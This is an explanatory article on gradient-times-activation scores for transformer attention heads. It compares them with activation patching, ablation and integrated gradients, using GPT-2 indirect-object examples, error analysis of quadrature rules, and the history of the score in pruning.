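# Gradient-times-activation scores for attention heads, and how well they approximate integrated gradients

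## What does it mean for an attention head to influence an output?

A gradient-times-activation score estimates how much one attention head contributes to a language model's output. Attention heads are small units that move information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Even a small model has more than a hundred of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, want to know which heads produce a given behaviour. They can test this directly by altering a head and running the model again. The score instead estimates the head's effect from derivatives, and one calculation covers every head.

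### What one head computes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that much of this research uses. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later component adds its output. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities for the next token.

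A head takes the residual stream as its input. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. Three learned matrices turn it into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

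Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector; the division by its square root comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head uses them to average the values, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The layer adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head adds.

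The original description of the transformer stacks the averages from all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) points out that this is the same as multiplying each head's average by its own block of the matrix and summing the results. The output of one head is therefore a definite vector, and because heads in the same layer are independent, a researcher can remove or replace that vector without affecting the layer's other heads.

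### The metric and the running example

The natural next word after "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" is "Jessica". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used this prompt as a test case in *AtP*. It is an example of indirect object identification, a well-studied task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this task and found a circuit (a subset of the model's components that carries out the task) with 26 heads.

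For this prompt, the model outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so measuring a head's influence requires reducing that output to a single number, called the metric. A common choice for the example is the logit difference, the logit of "Jessica" minus the logit of "Michael". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

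The choice of metric determines which heads can count as influential. For example, some part of the model has to predict that a person's name comes next, and that part raises the logits of "Jessica" and "Michael" alike. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that this effect cancels out of the logit difference. It would matter a great deal, though, if the metric were the probability of "Jessica". Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared several metrics in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and recommended the logit difference, partly because using probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

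A head can change the metric directly, through its own effect on the logits, or indirectly, through later heads. Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small that act directly. At the final position, these heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object and add a vector that raises that name's logit. Four "S-inhibition" heads in earlier layers act indirectly by changing the name movers' queries, so that the name movers attend less to the name that occurs twice. Comparing the S-inhibition heads' output with the logits alone would not reveal this influence, so a usable definition of influence has to include all downstream effects.

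### Patching and ablation

Activation patching meets that requirement by experiment. It needs a baseline, a value that stands for the head being absent or different. One way to get a baseline is to run the model on a second prompt that matches the first except in the detail of interest. For the running example, Kramár and colleagues changed the second "Michael" to "Ashley": "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Ashley gave a drink to". No name occurs twice now, and the sentence no longer singles out "Jessica". The original is the clean prompt and the altered one the counterfactual prompt. The procedure is then:

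1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save the output of the head under study.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Let all later layers compute from the new value, and record the metric again.

Write $a$ for the head's actual output on the clean prompt, $b$ for the baseline, and $M(\cdot)$ for the metric as a function of this one output, with everything before the head fixed and everything after it recomputed. The effect of the head is

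$$\Delta = M(a) - M(b)$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 2.3 after the swap. The effect is then 1.2. A negative effect means that the head lowers the correct answer's logit relative to the alternative, and Wang and colleagues found two clear cases in GPT-2 small. Kramár and colleagues subtract in the other order, but their metric is a loss, which rises when the model does worse, so a helpful head also has a positive effect in their formula.

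Ablation is the same procedure with a baseline that needs no second prompt. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this to each encoder head in a translation model, one at a time. Removing a head changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in half of those cases the translations improved. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over a set of texts. Wang and colleagues preferred it because zero is arbitrary and later layers may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset.

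These baselines define different effects. Swapping in the output from the "Ashley" prompt removes only the part of the head's contribution that depends on "Michael" occurring twice. Replacing the output with zeros removes the whole contribution, including anything related to English grammar or bars.

The result also depends on the direction of the swap. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish "noising", the procedure above, from "denoising", which copies the head's clean output into a run on the counterfactual prompt. Noising tests whether the head's clean output is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising one of them has no effect because the other still works, but denoising one of them restores the answer.

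Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call activation patching the "gold-standard" causal test, and most work on faster methods uses it as the benchmark. It has this status because its scores come from running the altered model, not from approximating what the later layers would do. However, each head needs its own run.

Still, patching measures something narrower than importance in the everyday sense. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small causes backup heads to take over their task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the experiment would register only the remaining 30%. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads on the indirect-object task and measured the logit difference, only one of the three name movers had an effect at least two standard deviations from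 the mean, their criterion for singling out a head. A score that predicted patching effects perfectly would miss the same contributions.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Patching measures the response to one specific and possibly large change. A gradient measures the response to very small ones. Suppose a researcher raises the first entry of the head's output by a tiny amount, leaves its other entries alone, and lets the rest of the model recompute. The change in the metric divided by the size of the nudge is the partial derivative for that entry. The gradient collects the partial derivatives for all $d$ entries into a vector:

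$$\nabla M(a) = \left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_d}\right)$$

Training a neural network uses gradients with respect to the model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the gradients are with respect to activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, also gives these gradients for every head's output in a single backward pass.

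A gradient describes a function only near the point where it is computed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, which would suggest that $x$ made no difference, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the function from 0 to 1.

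Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to take the gradient at every point on the way from a baseline to the actual input and to average. For a function $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the share of the $i$-th input is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the argument of $F$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is the distance moved in the $i$-th direction. In the one-variable example with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the function. In practice, we replace the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and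 colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent.

That the example comes out exactly right is no accident. For any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, the attributions satisfy

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness is appealing because the shares add up to the whole change in the function, so each one can count as a contribution to part of that change. Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness, but they can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal shares to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

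They devised the method for a network's inputs. Their main case was image recognition, where the $x_i$ are pixels and the baseline is a black image. For text, the baseline was word vectors set to zero. The formula doesn't require $x$ to be an input, however, and researchers soon applied attribution inside the network. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scored a transformer's attention weights and used the scores to decide which heads to prune. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the method to measure how strongly the activations in one hidden layer determine those in a later one.

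The right baseline is less obvious inside a network. A black image shows nothing, but a hidden vector of zeros has no such meaning, and Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose between zero and an average. One commenter on the post doubted that completeness is worth wanting, or that the slope near the baseline is useful for understanding the model's behaviour at the actual value. The reply was that attributions without some such bound are hardly attributions, though neither side claimed much confidence.

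### The score

The gradient-times-activation score keeps a single gradient, the one at the head's actual output, and multiplies it by that output:

$$s = a \cdot \nabla M(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} a_k \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k}$$

Suppose a head's output at one token position had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the gradient of the metric with respect to that output were (0.3, 0.1, −0.4). The score would be 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3, a prediction that zeroing the output would lower the metric by 0.3. Adding the scores from all token positions gives one score for the head. Michel and colleagues used this score to rank heads for pruning, taking the model's loss as the metric and averaging the score's absolute value over many examples.

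One forward and one backward pass give the score for every head on a prompt. Integrated gradients need dozens of passes, and patching needs a separate run for each head. But the score uses the slope at only one point, and for the function that flattens at $x = 1$, the same calculation gives 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. How well one gradient can replace the integral or the intervention depends on how the metric behaves between a head's actual output and its baseline.

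## How can one gradient stand in for an integrated gradient?

Suppose a researcher moves a head's output in a straight line from its baseline $b$ to its actual value $a$ and lets the later layers recompute at every point. The metric then traces a curve:

$$f(t) = M\big(b + t\,(a-b)\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Here $f(0)$ is the metric with the head at its baseline, $f(1)$ is the metric on the ordinary run, and patching measures the effect $\Delta = f(1) - f(0)$. The head's output may have hundreds of entries, but $t$ is a single number, so we can compare the score with patching and with integrated gradients using single-variable calculus.

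### The score as a slope

By the chain rule, the slope of the curve at any point is

$$f'(t) = (a-b)\cdot\nabla M\big(b + t\,(a-b)\big)$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that a function's total change is the integral of its slope:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt$$

Because the interval has length one, this integral is also the average slope. The gradient-times-activation score keeps only the slope at the end of the path, where the head has its actual value:

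$$f'(1) = (a-b)\cdot\nabla M(a)$$

If the baseline $b$ is zero, the right-hand side is $a\cdot\nabla M(a)$, which is the score $s$. If $b$ is the head's output on a counterfactual prompt, the right-hand side is the attribution-patching estimate. The two differ only in the vector that multiplies the gradient.

If $f$ is a straight line, its slope is the same everywhere and the score equals the effect exactly. The metric only has to be straight on the segment between $b$ and $a$, and can bend in any way elsewhere. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a small text classifier that meets this condition. It has one attention layer with $K$ heads, and its output is

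$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\cdot h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the output of head $i$ and $w_i$ a fixed vector of weights. Setting $h_i$ to zero lowers $F$ by $w_i\cdot h_i/K$. The gradient with respect to $h_i$ is $w_i/K$, so the score is $w_i\cdot h_i/K$ as well. Each head still uses a softmax to compute its attention weights, but that happens before the head's output, where the path begins. Lopardo and colleagues were interested in explanations of individual words, and for those the softmax does matter, because a word's vector has to pass through it. In a deeper model, a head's output also passes through later nonlinear layers on its way to the logits, so the curve usually bends.

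### The error when the curve bends

For a curve with a second derivative, integration by parts gives the error exactly:

$$s - \Delta = \int_0^1 t\,f''(t)\,dt$$

The score is too high if the curve is convex, because the slope rises along the path and ends above its average, and too low if the curve is concave. Because of the factor $t$, a bend near the head's actual value contributes almost fully to the error, while one near the baseline contributes almost nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues' flattening function is an example with a single sharp corner. On the path from 0 to 2, its slope in $t$ drops from 2 to 0 halfway along. The error is the change in slope times the position of the corner, $-2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$, which equals the score of 0 minus the true effect of 1.

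"Too high" and "too low" refer to signed numbers here. If a head lowers the metric, its curve falls, and a falling curve that levels off is convex. The head's score is then too high, meaning not negative enough. Whether a head raises or lowers the metric, its score is too close to zero if the curve levels off towards the actual value.

When the curvature changes little along the path, the integral is close to half the second derivative at the actual value:

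$$s - \Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f''(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a-b)^{\top} H\,(a-b)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives of the metric with respect to the head's output. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write the error as this term plus an integral of the difference between the curvature along the path and the curvature at the actual output. Zhang and Wang show that the integral is at most $L_3\lVert a-b\rVert^3/6$ if the metric is twice continuously differentiable near the path and its Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance.

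The assumption is reasonable for most current transformers because softmax and the common activation functions GeLU and SiLU are smooth, as are normalisation layers unless their input has no variance. To test the bound, Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from the Hessian at three points on each path. The bound held for 82% of the component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, so the exceptions don't contradict the theorem.

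The error also depends on the step size, which is the distance between $a$ and $b$. Halving this distance halves the score but cuts the leading error to a quarter, so the error relative to the score is also halved. The score is accurate on any smooth curve if the step is small enough, but real patches have a fixed size, which may not be small enough.

The leading term can also badly understate the error. Suppose the metric depends on a one-number head output $h$ through $\tanh(3h)$, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, and that $h = 1$. Setting $h$ to zero lowers the metric by 0.995. The score is $3\,(1 - \tanh^2 3) = 0.030$, so the error is about $-0.97$, but the leading term, half the second derivative at $h = 1$, is only $-0.09$ because the slope and curvature are both small where the function levels off. A second-order correction at $h = 1$ would raise the estimate from 0.03 to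 only 0.12.

### Sampling the slope elsewhere

The score is the crudest form of quadrature, which means estimating an integral from a few values of the integrand. It uses a single value, taken at the end of the interval. Using the midpoint works better. If the curvature is constant, the slope at the midpoint equals the average slope, so the midpoint estimate is wrong only when the curvature changes. Its error shrinks with the cube of the distance between $a$ and $b$, while the endpoint estimate's error shrinks with the square.

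The table compares several rules on the tanh example, where the correct answer is 0.995. Errors are the estimate minus the true effect.

| Rule | Slopes used | Leading error | Estimate for $\tanh(3h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (the score) | $f'(1)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}f''$ | 0.030 |
| Midpoint | $f'(\tfrac{1}{2})$ | $-\tfrac{1}{24}f'''$ | 0.542 |
| Trapezoid | average of $f'(0)$ and $f'(1)$ | $\tfrac{1}{12}f'''$ | 1.515 |
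| $m$ endpoints, $m = 10$ | $f'(0.1), f'(0.2), \dots, f'(1)$ | proportional to $1/m$ | 0.846 |
| $m$ midpoints, $m = 10$ | $f'(0.05), f'(0.15), \dots, f'(0.95)$ | proportional to $1/m^2$ | 0.995 |

A single midpoint gradient does far better than the endpoint here but still misses nearly half of the effect. The order of an error describes how fast it shrinks as steps get smaller, and one step across this curve is large. With ten steps, the difference between the rules is clear. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints for this reason in a method that applies integrated gradients to patching, where the original implementation used endpoints. The extra accuracy requires no more gradients. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured the slower $1/m$ rate on synthetic data with 100 features, where the gap between the sum of the attributions and the total change shrank in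 inverse proportion to the number of steps.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, tested the midpoint rule on language models. They replaced the whole residual stream vector at a position, rather than one head's output, with the vector from a second prompt. In their cleanest test, they replaced the vector at the last position in the final layer. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow, so swapping the vector has exactly the same effect on the output as swapping the whole prompt.

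Most of the test sets contained every pair of prompts in both orders. Attribution patching takes the gradient at the start of the path, and reversing the prompts moves the start to the other end, so averaging over both orders gives the trapezoid rule. Given the leading errors in the table, the midpoint estimate should be wrong by half as much as this average, in the opposite direction. Across 13 models, the two errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither was zero, and the median ratio of the midpoint error to the average's error was −0.52. The midpoint estimate was typically within 4% of the true effect in every model.

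A ratio so close to −0.5, compared with −0.87 in the tanh example, suggests that the metric curves only slightly between two prompts at the final layer. But the final layer is a favourable place to test, because so little of the network remains. Tanyel and Ayvaz also left out a fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, after seeing its results. That model passes its final logits through a tanh, and the approximation was less accurate there. At earlier layers of six small models, the midpoint estimate was closer than the endpoint estimate to the patching effect at 79 to 86% of tested locations, depending on the model.

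Averaging attribution-patching scores over both orders does not, in general, give the trapezoid rule for a single head. The rule needs the slopes at both ends of one curve, and the two gradients belong to the same curve only if everything the output depends on passes through the swapped vector. When a researcher patches one head, the other heads keep their clean outputs. The gradient from the counterfactual run is computed with all the other heads at their counterfactual outputs too, so it is the slope of a different curve.

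### One head on its own path

The endpoint rule remains in use because it takes less compute than the midpoint rule. All heads can share the gradient at $t = 1$, because every head has its actual output there. At $t = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the head under study has to be halfway to its baseline while the others are not, so each head needs its own forward and backward pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz could justify the extra computation because they studied many directions within one vector and could use the same midpoint gradient for all of them.

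For a researcher who wants one number per head, even perfect integration on such a path gives nothing new. Call it a single-head path, since one head moves and everything after it recomputes. Write $\text{IG}_k$ for the integrated gradient of the $k$-th entry of the head's output. Adding up all $d$ entries and moving the sum inside the integral gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\text{IG}_k = \int_0^1 (a-b)\cdot\nabla M\big(b + t\,(a-b)\big)\,dt = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt = M(a) - M(b)$$

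The last expression is the effect of replacing the head's output with its baseline, so on a single-head path, integrated gradients summed over the head's dimensions equal the ablation effect exactly. The same holds for a counterfactual baseline, and for a head whose output changes at all token positions together, since $a$ and $b$ can hold the outputs from every position. It also holds when the metric has kinks, such as those from ReLU, as long as the metric doesn't jump. A curved path would give the same sum as a straight one, because the integral of a gradient depends only on where the path starts and ends.

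This is completeness applied to one head. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that if the input and the baseline differ in only one variable, its attribution must equal the whole difference in the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of interpretability methods, makes the same point about hidden vectors. If the baseline is the vector's value on another input, integrated gradients reproduce the result of patching, although the paper adds that this would be an inefficient way to compute it.

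Zhang and colleagues' measurements show how inefficient it is to integrate along a separate path for each neuron. In Gemma-2-9B, where one MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, they did this for only 256 neurons per layer and kept the attribution-patching estimates for the rest. With four points per path, this took about 73 seconds per layer. Patching every neuron in the layer, which has no approximation error, took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task.

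On the indirect-object task, the integration reduced the total error from 1.47% to 1.31% of the summed effects. Using eight points doubled the time and left the error at 1.31%, so the integrals were already accurate and the remaining error came from neurons outside the 256. Exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates for 2.6 seconds gave a slightly lower error of 1.29%. The times would differ for heads, which are fewer than neurons and have vector outputs, but an integral along one head's path needs several forward and backward passes, while patching the head needs one forward pass.

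### Many heads on a joint path

Integration gives an answer different from ablation only when other parts of the model move as well. On a joint path, all the heads under study go from their baselines to their actual values together. Let $F$ be the metric as a function of all their outputs, and let $a$ and $b$ now collect the actual and baseline outputs of every head. Head $i$ receives

$$J_i = (a_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_i F\big(b + t\,(a-b)\big)\,dt$$

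where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to that head's output. By completeness, the $J_i$ add up to $F(a) - F(b)$, the effect of replacing all the heads at once. One backward pass at each point gives the slopes for every head, so $m$ points cost $m$ passes in total, however many heads there are. A discussion under the post by Apollo Research makes a similar comparison. For a single interaction, ablation is faster than integration, but for all the connections between two layers, integration can be faster because its gradients cover many of them together.

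*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) interprets integrated gradients causally. At each point on the path, the partial derivative is the effect of raising one unit very slightly while the other units are held at their values there, and the integral averages these effects. A joint path over attention heads therefore measures each head's contribution while the others are partly ablated too, whereas ablating a single head measures its contribution with the others intact.

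A head in a later layer normally responds to heads in earlier layers, so the researcher has to choose between holding the later head's output on the straight line and letting it respond. A common alternative is to interpolate the model's input and let every head's output change in response. *What Drives Representation Steering?* gives a formula of this kind, which multiplies the full difference in a component's output by its average gradient along the input path. These products need not add up to the total change, because head outputs generally don't move in straight lines when the input does.

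### Three small examples

The following functions treat each head's output as a single number. Every head is at 1, and the baseline is 0.

| Metric | Score per head | Ablation effect per head | Joint-path integral per head | Effect of zeroing all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(3h)$ | 0.03 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| $h_1 h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $h_1 + h_2 - h_1 h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

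The first metric shows saturation, meaning the local slope is close to zero although a large change would move the output. There is only one head, so the joint path is the same as the single-head path and integration agrees with ablation. The gradient-times-activation score misses 97% of the effect, an approximation error that more gradients along the path would fix.

In the second metric the heads cooperate, since the product is zero unless both are active. Something similar happens inside attention when one earlier head supplies a later head's query and another supplies the key, because the later head multiplies the two together. With $h_2$ fixed at 1, the metric is simply $h_1$. That is a straight line, so the score is exact. Removing either head destroys the whole output, and each one has an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, twice the total, because ablation counts the same loss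 once for each head. On the joint path both outputs equal $t$, so the slope for $h_1$ is

$$\frac{\partial (h_1 h_2)}{\partial h_1} = h_2 = t, \qquad \int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and each head receives half of the total.

The two heads are redundant under the third metric, which equals 1 if either head is at 1. The slope for $h_1$ is $1 - h_2$, which is 0 when both heads are on, so the score is 0. The ablation effect is also 0, because the remaining head keeps the metric at 1. On the joint path the slope is $1 - t$, which again integrates to a half. Ranking heads by the score would miss both heads, and so would patching them one at a time.

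Joint-path integration detects the redundant heads because the path also passes through states in which neither head is fully on. When both heads are off, switching on $h_1$ raises the third metric from 0 to 1. This denoising effect of 1 and the noising effect of 0 average to the joint-path value of 0.5. For the second metric, the noising effect is 1 and the denoising effect is 0, so the average is the same. Joint-path integration therefore gives cooperating and redundant heads the same value, although they behave in opposite ways under ablation.

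The general relation between the two quantities follows from a second-order expansion. Let $t_i$ be the fraction of the way that head $i$ has moved from its baseline to its actual value, and let $G_{ij}$ be the second derivative of the metric with respect to $t_i$ and $t_j$, with all heads at their actual values. For head $i$, with score $s_i$ and ablation effect $\Delta_i$:

$$\Delta_i \approx s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}G_{ii}, \qquad J_i \approx \Delta_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}$$

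Ablation differs from the score because of the output's curvature in that head's own activation, and the joint-path integral differs from ablation because of the head's interactions with all the other heads. The interaction term is 1 for $h_1 h_2$, which lowers the joint-path value from 1 to 0.5, and −1 for the redundant pair, which raises the value from 0 to 0.5. A gap between the score and a joint-path integral therefore does not prove that the score approximates ablation badly.

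In real models, the interactions can be much larger than a head's own curvature. In a study of the noise in a method for estimating curvature, Zhang and colleagues measured both for all 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. They took the square root of the sum of each head's squared interaction terms. For the median head, this was 77 times the head's own curvature term, compared with 5.8 times when they included only 32 heads. Squaring removes the signs, so positive and negative interactions could still cancel in the sum that separates the joint path from ablation. Unless they mostly cancel, the score will often be closer to a head's ablation effect than the joint-path integral is, even though the integral uses many more gradients.

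## Which part of the head, which baseline and which metric does the score use?

Some papers score a head by multiplying its attention weights by their gradients. Others do the same with the value vectors or the head's output, or take the derivative with respect to a factor that scales the output. With a zero baseline, all of these give the same number. The baseline and metric matter more, because they can change the ranking of the heads.

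### One score in several forms

Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to the head's output $h_i$ at position $i$. The output is a weighted sum, $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O v_j$, so the score added up over positions is

$$s = \sum_i g_i\cdot h_i = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = g_i\cdot W_O v_j$$

The number $c_{ij}$ is the rate at which the metric rises as the head puts more weight on position $j$ when it computes its output at position $i$. The other forms follow from the chain rule:

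- **Attention weights.** The derivative with respect to $A_{ij}$ is $c_{ij}$. Multiplying each weight by its derivative and adding up gives $\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}c_{ij} = s$.
- **Values.** The gradient with respect to $v_j$ is $\sum_i A_{ij} W_O^{\top} g_i$. Its dot product with $v_j$ is $\sum_i A_{ij}c_{ij}$, and the sum over $j$ is again $s$.
- **A gate.** Multiply the head's output by a number $\xi$ at every position. At $\xi = 1$, the derivative of the metric with respect to $\xi$ is $\sum_i g_i\cdot h_i = s$.

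Doubling all the attention weights, all the values or the gate doubles the head's output, so each derivative measures the response to the same change. We can take the output before or after the projection $W_O$, because the projection is also linear. The proof treats each attention weight as free to change alone, although the softmax makes them add up to one, so we have to take the gradient with respect to the weights after the softmax.

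In models where several heads share one set of keys and values, the value form gives only the sum of those heads' scores. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a similar ambiguity by leaving out the shared key and value matrices when it swaps a head's weights between two models.

The gate form also predicts the effect of scaling a head's output without removing it. A gain of $\gamma$ changes the metric by about $(\gamma - 1)\,s$. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, scale selected heads this way and found that a gain of 1.14 worked best in their tests. They select heads by where the heads attend, without using gradients. A gain of 1.14 changes the gate by 0.14, about a seventh of the change that removes the head, so if the metric varies smoothly with the gate, the relative error of the linear prediction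 would be about a seventh as large.

Queries, keys and pre-softmax logits give a different number. Write $\ell_{ij} = q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ for the logit that the softmax turns into $A_{ij}$. The derivative of the softmax gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\ell_{ij}\frac{\partial M}{\partial \ell_{ij}} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\ell_{ij}\,(c_{ij} - \bar c_i), \qquad \bar c_i = \sum_j A_{ij}c_{ij}$$

Multiplying queries or keys by their gradients gives this total too, because $\ell_{ij}$ is linear in each of them. The total at each position is the covariance between the logits and the $c_{ij}$ under the attention weights. Setting the query to zero makes every logit zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly but still writes to the residual stream. The total therefore estimates how much the head's choice of positions matters, and leaves out what the head would contribute with even attention.

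Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights 0.75 and 0.25, which correspond to logits of 1.10 and 0, and that $c$ is 2 for the first position and 0 for the second. The head's score is $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, and the logit version is $0.75 \times 1.10 \times (2 - 1.5) = 0.41$. If the later layers are linear, removing the head lowers the metric by 1.5, which equals the head's score. Evening out its attention lowers the metric by 0.5, which the logit version approximates. The logit version can also miss influential heads when their softmaxes are saturated.

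*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) lists the attention-weight form as "Taylor-based importance". On any one prompt, this form equals the score that Michel and colleagues derived from a gate. *Greedy-Gnorm*'s own method multiplies the sizes of the gradients with respect to the head's query, key and value matrices. This product measures sensitivity to changes in those matrices, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing the head because it ignores the size and direction of the head's output.

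### From pruning to patching

The score comes from research on making networks smaller. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to delete feature maps from image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter produces. They expanded the loss to first order around the current activation, set the activation to zero and kept the absolute value of the predicted change. They dropped the remainder mainly because it required a lot of computation, and partly because they expected ReLU networks to have small second-order terms.

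An older method, Optimal Brain Damage (1990), ignored the first-order term, because training drives the average gradient towards zero, and used the second-order term instead. Molchanov and colleagues answered that the first-order term averages to zero over examples but is not zero on individual examples. If its values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. This average is large for a feature map whose activation often matters, even if it helps and hurts equally often.

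Michel and colleagues applied this to attention heads. They gave each head a gate and defined its importance as

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial h(x)}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $h(x)$ holds the head's output at every position. Removing heads in order of increasing importance, they could delete about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT, a text-classification model in their tests, before performance noticeably fell. The ordering worked better than one based on the measured effect of removing each head alone. This doesn't mean that the score measures single-head effects better than ablation does. Their test removed many heads together, and a head's effect changes once others are missing.

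*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) brought the Taylor score from pruning into the search for circuits in image networks. Nanda, in work that began at the AI company Anthropic, arrived at attribution patching from activation patching. The formula has the same structure, but it replaces the zero baseline with the activation from a second prompt:

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{counterfactual}})\cdot\nabla M(a_{\text{counterfactual}})$$

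Nanda took the gradient on the counterfactual run because he wanted to predict the effect of copying a clean activation into that run. The purpose had also changed from finding the lowest-scoring heads, which pruning researchers can safely delete, to finding the highest-scoring heads for circuit research.

### The baseline

The score for any baseline $b$ is $(a - b)\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient from the clean run. Changing the baseline requires only another dot product, but it can change the score considerably. The head from the earlier example has output (2, −1, 0.5) and gradient (0.3, 0.1, −0.4), so its score against zero is 0.3. If its average output is (1.5, −1, 0.5), its score against the mean is 0.15. If its output on the counterfactual prompt is (2, −1, 1.5), its score against that output is 0.4.

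Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the real effects of several baselines in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They replaced each head and each MLP in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each baseline's ranking of the components and the ranking from counterfactual prompts.

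| Baseline | What replaces the output | Question it answers | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What does the whole output contribute? | 0.590 |
| Mean | The average output over a set of prompts | What does the output add beyond its usual value? | 0.825 |
| Resample | The output on a random prompt from the same task | What happens if the head responds to the wrong prompt? | 0.828 |
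| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without the head's information? | 0.907 |
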